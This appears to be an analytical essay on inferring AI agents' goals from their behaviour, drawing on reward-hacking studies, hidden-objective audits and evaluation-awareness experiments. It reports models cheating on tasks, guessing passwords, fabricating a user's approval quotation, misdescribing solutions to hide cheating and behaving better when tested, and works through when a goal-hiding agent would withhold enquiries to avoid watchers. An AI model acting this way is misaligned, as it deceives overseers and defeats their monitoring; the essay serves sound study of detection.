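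METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Across all tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. One possible reason is that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. A low rate on other tasks is weak evidence that a model doesn't care about its score, since it may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

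METR also had people do its tasks, and paid them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. This suggests that the tasks don't require such enquiries, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, gives more recent figures. Anthropic had another AI model check training episodes for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On coding tasks that several recent models shared, the checking model flagged between roughly 20% and 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Cheating that earned a reward was far rarer. On a large family of coding tasks, the rate was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12%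 and 0.44% for earlier models.

An agent's attempts to find answers are more useful than its successes for inferring its goals, because success also depends on how well the developers have protected the answers. But attempts are harder to classify. As Anthropic notes, whether such behaviour is bad often depends on the context, and a programmer who looks for existing tests may be doing the job properly.

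In the same training records, the model reasoned about a grader in most of the longer coding episodes when training began, even though the instructions in those episodes hadn't mentioned one. The rate changed little during training. Anthropic believes most of these episodes involved no attempt to exploit the grader. Reasoning about a grader is therefore weaker evidence of score-seeking than searching for the grader's answers.

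### Wish, habit or misreading

An agent that looks for stored answers may have a lasting goal of getting high scores. It may also be repeating something that worked in training, or it may think the task allows looking them up.

METR's results are evidence that misreading the user's intent does not explain every case. After o3 produced the plan to find the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it said no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its actions were what the user wanted, so misreading may explain part of the behaviour.

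METR also tried changing the instructions for another task, with 20 runs for each version. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR told it to use only methods that the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 of 20. The three-run increase may be chance, but a model that had misread the task should have cheated much less after the clarification. If the new wording had cut the true rate to 50%, only about one in 50,000 sets of 20 runs would include 19 or more with plans to cheat. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

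*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared o3 with four other models from 2024 and 2025 in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. The models faced the same scenarios, so ambiguous wording alone can't explain the difference, though some models may be worse than others at interpreting it.

There is better evidence for habit. In one of METR's programming tasks, the agent often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training could have instilled the behaviour. An agent seeking a high score would do the same if it wrongly believed the answers were there, but so would an agent that had found answers in similar places during training and looked there out of habit.

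Anthropic traced one such habit, guessing passwords, to some of its training tasks, which showed the model a login screen without giving it a password and rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic built new tasks with the same obstacle, every Claude model it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain a login in every run. Models had also learned in training to search for files containing answers. In tests on unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 reward hacked in some way about 15% of the time. Anthropic concluded that about half of its computer-use training environments either encouraged hacking or made it possible, and withdrew them until it could improve them.

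The password guesses also show how hard it is to find enquiries that the task doesn't explain. The user had asked for something behind the login screen, so getting past it helped with the task. The guesses are evidence that the model gave little weight to whether it had permission, but not that it had another goal.

A habit and a wish for high scores usually lead to the same enquiries, because training created the habit by rewarding those enquiries. The two can lead to different enquiries when the old method stops working. If an agent knew that using the stored answers would lower its score, it would stop looking for them if it wanted a high score, but might carry on if it was acting from habit. An agent that wants high scores should also adopt unfamiliar methods that raise its score. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, so it treats the cheating as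 evidence of what they learned in training. Cheating without a reward fits a habit well. It also fits a wish for high scores as such, but it fits a wish for the reward itself only if the model mistook the test for training.

### Models with a planted goal

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving a model a goal themselves and seeing whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training. They also taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then trained it to hide what it was doing. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one of the beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate.

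Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its goal. Those three could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. The most useful evidence therefore came from the training data and the model's internal workings, with its answers as a further source, and none came from what the model chose to look up.

*Diff Mining* exposes the same planted goal in another way. It compares the probability a model gives each possible next word before and after the training that changed it. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. "AI" appeared several times near the top of the list, which pointed to the theme connecting all 52. This method requires access to an earlier version of the model, which an outside observer of an agent's searches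 wouldn't usually have.

AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator used various tools to try to identify each model's behaviour, and did best with tools that had another model write varied prompts for the model being tested. Here too, the evidence came from the models' responses to the investigator's enquiries, not from enquiries the models made themselves.

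The model that Marks and colleagues trained had little reason to look anything up, because its training had already taught it which responses reward models supposedly score highly. To test whether a model's enquiries reveal its goal, researchers would have to train it to seek high scores without teaching it what earns them, then give it a way to search.

No published study appears to have directly measured how much an AI agent's enquiries reveal about its final goals. The method that Shahriar and colleagues used for private facts could be adapted to do this. Researchers could train copies of one model to have different goals, give every copy the same task, and offer each a choice of sources that are equally useful for the task but each suit a different goal. They could then calculate a likelihood ratio by comparing how often copies with a given goal chose the matching source with how often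 the other copies chose it. This ratio might overstate the evidence available in practice, since a goal deliberately trained into a model may be stronger or simpler than one that arises by accident.

### Agents without a task

When an agent has no assigned task, none of its enquiries can be attributed to one. For *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran agents without a task, letting them work for many cycles with a memory that carried over from one to the next. In 18 runs with six models, the agents either carried out long projects, ran experiments to investigate their own thinking, or reflected on their own nature.

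The patterns depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run. This is limited evidence of stability, because there were only three runs per model on average. A model that picked one of the three patterns at random would repeat it in all three runs one time in nine, so among six such models, the expected number that would look perfectly consistent by luck is 0.67. The patterns also describe kinds of activity rather than subjects. Two agents that both carry out projects might study different subjects, and an observer looking for goals would want to know whether each agent returned to the same one.

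Even if an agent consistently chooses the same subject, that subject need not be a goal. An agent that always writes about consciousness may care about it, or training may have made it the most natural subject for an AI system with nothing to do. The agent may also see being left alone as a task, and an interesting project as a good response. And when the choice has no consequences, even a slight tendency can determine it.

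Observers could learn more by making the agent's favourite subject harder to study. Suppose an agent spends its free time reading about prime numbers. If it switches to another subject as soon as reading about primes takes twice as many steps, its interest was slight. If it keeps reading about primes when that takes ten times as many steps and easier subjects are available, it has shown a preference of some strength, though the observer still has to ask what the agent wants the knowledge for.

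### Keys that open nothing

Some things attract an agent even when they are useless to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time through a grid towards a goal square. It could see the whole grid, so it did not need to explore.

In one version, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them took it towards the key. That is a modest bias, because perhaps half of all random wrong moves would have done the same.

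In a third version, there were two equally short paths to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. One hypothesis is that the agent had no interest in keys and was equally likely to take either path. Each run gives an average of about 0.09 bits of evidence against this hypothesis, so a hundred runs give about 9 bits. An observer would be right to conclude that the key affected the agent's behaviour, but could easily also conclude that the agent wanted keys.

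The researchers suggest instead that the model may have learned from its training data that keys usually bring progress in games, and failed to suppress that association. If so, the preference for the key's path is a false signature, a regular behaviour that looks like evidence of a goal but has another cause. Similarly, an agent searching for information might open a file named "passwords" or "answers" because such files matter in many of the stories and puzzles it has learned from.

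The agent usually took the key when it was on one of the best paths, but only 17% of the time when fetching it apparently meant a detour. This suggests that the agent didn't want keys for their own sake. If it had, it should have been willing to walk a few extra squares, since it had little else to use its moves for.

Some of the agent's wrong moves may have come from mistaken beliefs. In the basic version of the task, the researchers trained a program to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement must be luck, because there are only four directions and a move will often be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Still, an observer who knew only the real grid would probably have mistaken some sensible moves for signs of a different goal.

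### The goal behind the goal

When the agent had to open the door, it needed the key first, so its early moves were the same as if it had wanted only the key. An observer could have identified this subgoal early on, but could tell what it was for only when the agent picked up the key and kept going.

This limits what any trace can reveal. Write *F* for an agent's final goal, *S* for its current subgoal and *e* for its behaviour. If the final goal affects the behaviour only through the choice of subgoal, then

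$$P(e \mid F) = \sum_S P(e \mid S)\,P(S \mid F)$$

Even an observer who is certain of an agent's subgoal can learn no more about its final goal than the subgoal reveals. Suppose that an agent that wants to please its developers would aim for high training scores with probability 0.6, and one that wants to prevent any change to its goals would do so with probability 0.9 (both figures are invented). Even if the agent's searches make it a thousand times more likely that it is aiming for high scores than that it isn't, they favour the second final goal over the first by only 1.5 to 1, or 0.6 bits.

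METR raises the possibility that a model whose goals differ from its developers' might cheat in training so that training doesn't remove those goals. High scores would then be a convergent instrumental goal, so a search for hidden answers would reveal no more about the model's final goals than ROME's apparent pursuit of cryptocurrency does.

Anthropic monitored how its staff used Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, a check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic judged that the model did such things to complete the user's task and not for any independent goal. That is the natural reading, because the deletion would have freed computing power that the user's experiment needed. But completing assigned tasks can be a convergent instrumental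 goal, one that is useful for many different final goals. The cases are therefore much weaker evidence about the model's final goal than about its immediate one.

To find the goal behind a subgoal, an observer can wait until the agent achieves the subgoal, as with the key, or make the subgoal unnecessary. For example, an agent might be told that its training has ended and nothing can change its goals any more. An agent that wanted high scores only to protect its goals would then lose interest in them, whereas one that valued scores for their own sake would keep seeking them. The agent would have to believe what it was told, though, and it might suspect a test.

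### When a model thinks it is in a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of what happened inside its models during simulated scenarios. The analysis linked a model's belief that the situation was a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report how much these beliefs changed the models' behaviour, or whether they made it better or worse.

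A small experiment suggests how much telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a sentence at the start of the instructions saying that the model was in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice describes them as tentative.

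The difference between 34% and 7% greatly affects how much an observer can learn from good behaviour. Suppose an observer sees ten independent runs without any cheating and wants to know whether the model cheats at Fable 5.2's rates or never cheats. The runs favour "never cheats" by 64 to 1 (6 bits) if the model doesn't suspect a test, but by only 2 to 1 (1 bit) if it has been told about the benchmark.

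The fall has several possible explanations. A model that knows it is in a test may behave well to avoid being caught. A score-seeker would also cheat less, because good behaviour earns a high score in a benchmark that measures behaviour. And a model that had thought the shortcut was acceptable might take the sentence as a hint that it wasn't. Of the explanations for cheating discussed earlier, a fixed habit fits Fable 5.2 least well, although it would fit Fable 5.1. Researchers could distinguish between some of the other explanations by telling the model instead that only its final score counts. A score-seeker should then cheat more, whereas a model that wants to avoid being caught would have no new reason to.

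*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On a benchmark of temptations to cheat that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, and it sometimes misdescribed its solutions in ways that made the cheating hard to spot. A model's lower cheating rate on tests built to tempt it may therefore partly reflect its skill at recognising those tests.

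### What imitation costs

An agent can try to hide its goal by making the enquiries that an agent with a more acceptable goal would make, but it then goes without information that would serve its own goal. In the earlier example, a miner who passes as a farmer takes the flood record and gives up an ore survey worth 3, while a farmer who passes as a miner gives up a flood record worth 2. If a disguise is worth 2.5 to either of them, and both always choose the option worth most to them, only the farmer will adopt one. An observer can then rule out a disguised miner when somebody chooses the flood record, but somebody who chooses the survey may be a disguised farmer.

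An agent can hide its goal by seeking only the information that a pretended goal would call for. It loses nothing if both goals call for the same information, as with the doctor and the poisoner when each must give a drug. It loses a lot if the hidden goal depends on facts that the pretended goal gives no reason to seek. An AI agent that pretends to care only about its assigned task gives up whatever it could have gained from enquiries of its own.

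The agent can disguise its goal without giving up all of those enquiries. In the example of the slow program, task-only agents look for the stored answers 12% of the time, perhaps out of carelessness. A score-seeker that also looks 12% of the time gives the observer no evidence of its goal. Without the disguise it would look 88% of the time, so it gives up the search in 76% of tasks. Each search has a net value of 2 to the agent, so the disguise loses it about 1.5 per task on average.

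The losses from imitating an honest agent add up over time. If the score-seeker would lose 100 by being exposed, and every task has different answers, then after 66 tasks it has given up more than it would have lost through exposure. An agent that needs a steady supply of information therefore loses too much if it imitates for long. An agent that needs a single fact can wait for a safe moment, and until then its record will look the same as an honest agent's.

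An agent with goals beyond its task gives up less if it can tell when somebody is watching, because it only has to hide those goals then. It should hold back from an enquiry if the chance that somebody is watching, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the value of the enquiry. If the enquiry is worth 2 and the loss would be 100, the agent should hold back whenever it thinks the chance is above 2%. An observer can raise that threshold by offering something more valuable. If the enquiry were worth 40, the agent would go ahead unless it thought the chance was above 40%. But an agent that finds an unusually valuable secret left unguarded also has good reason to suspect a test.

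An agent that can make an enquiry without leaving a trace can get the information it wants and still appear to be pursuing only its assigned task. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the company's most capable models at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The tests measured ability and don't show that the model had anything to hide.
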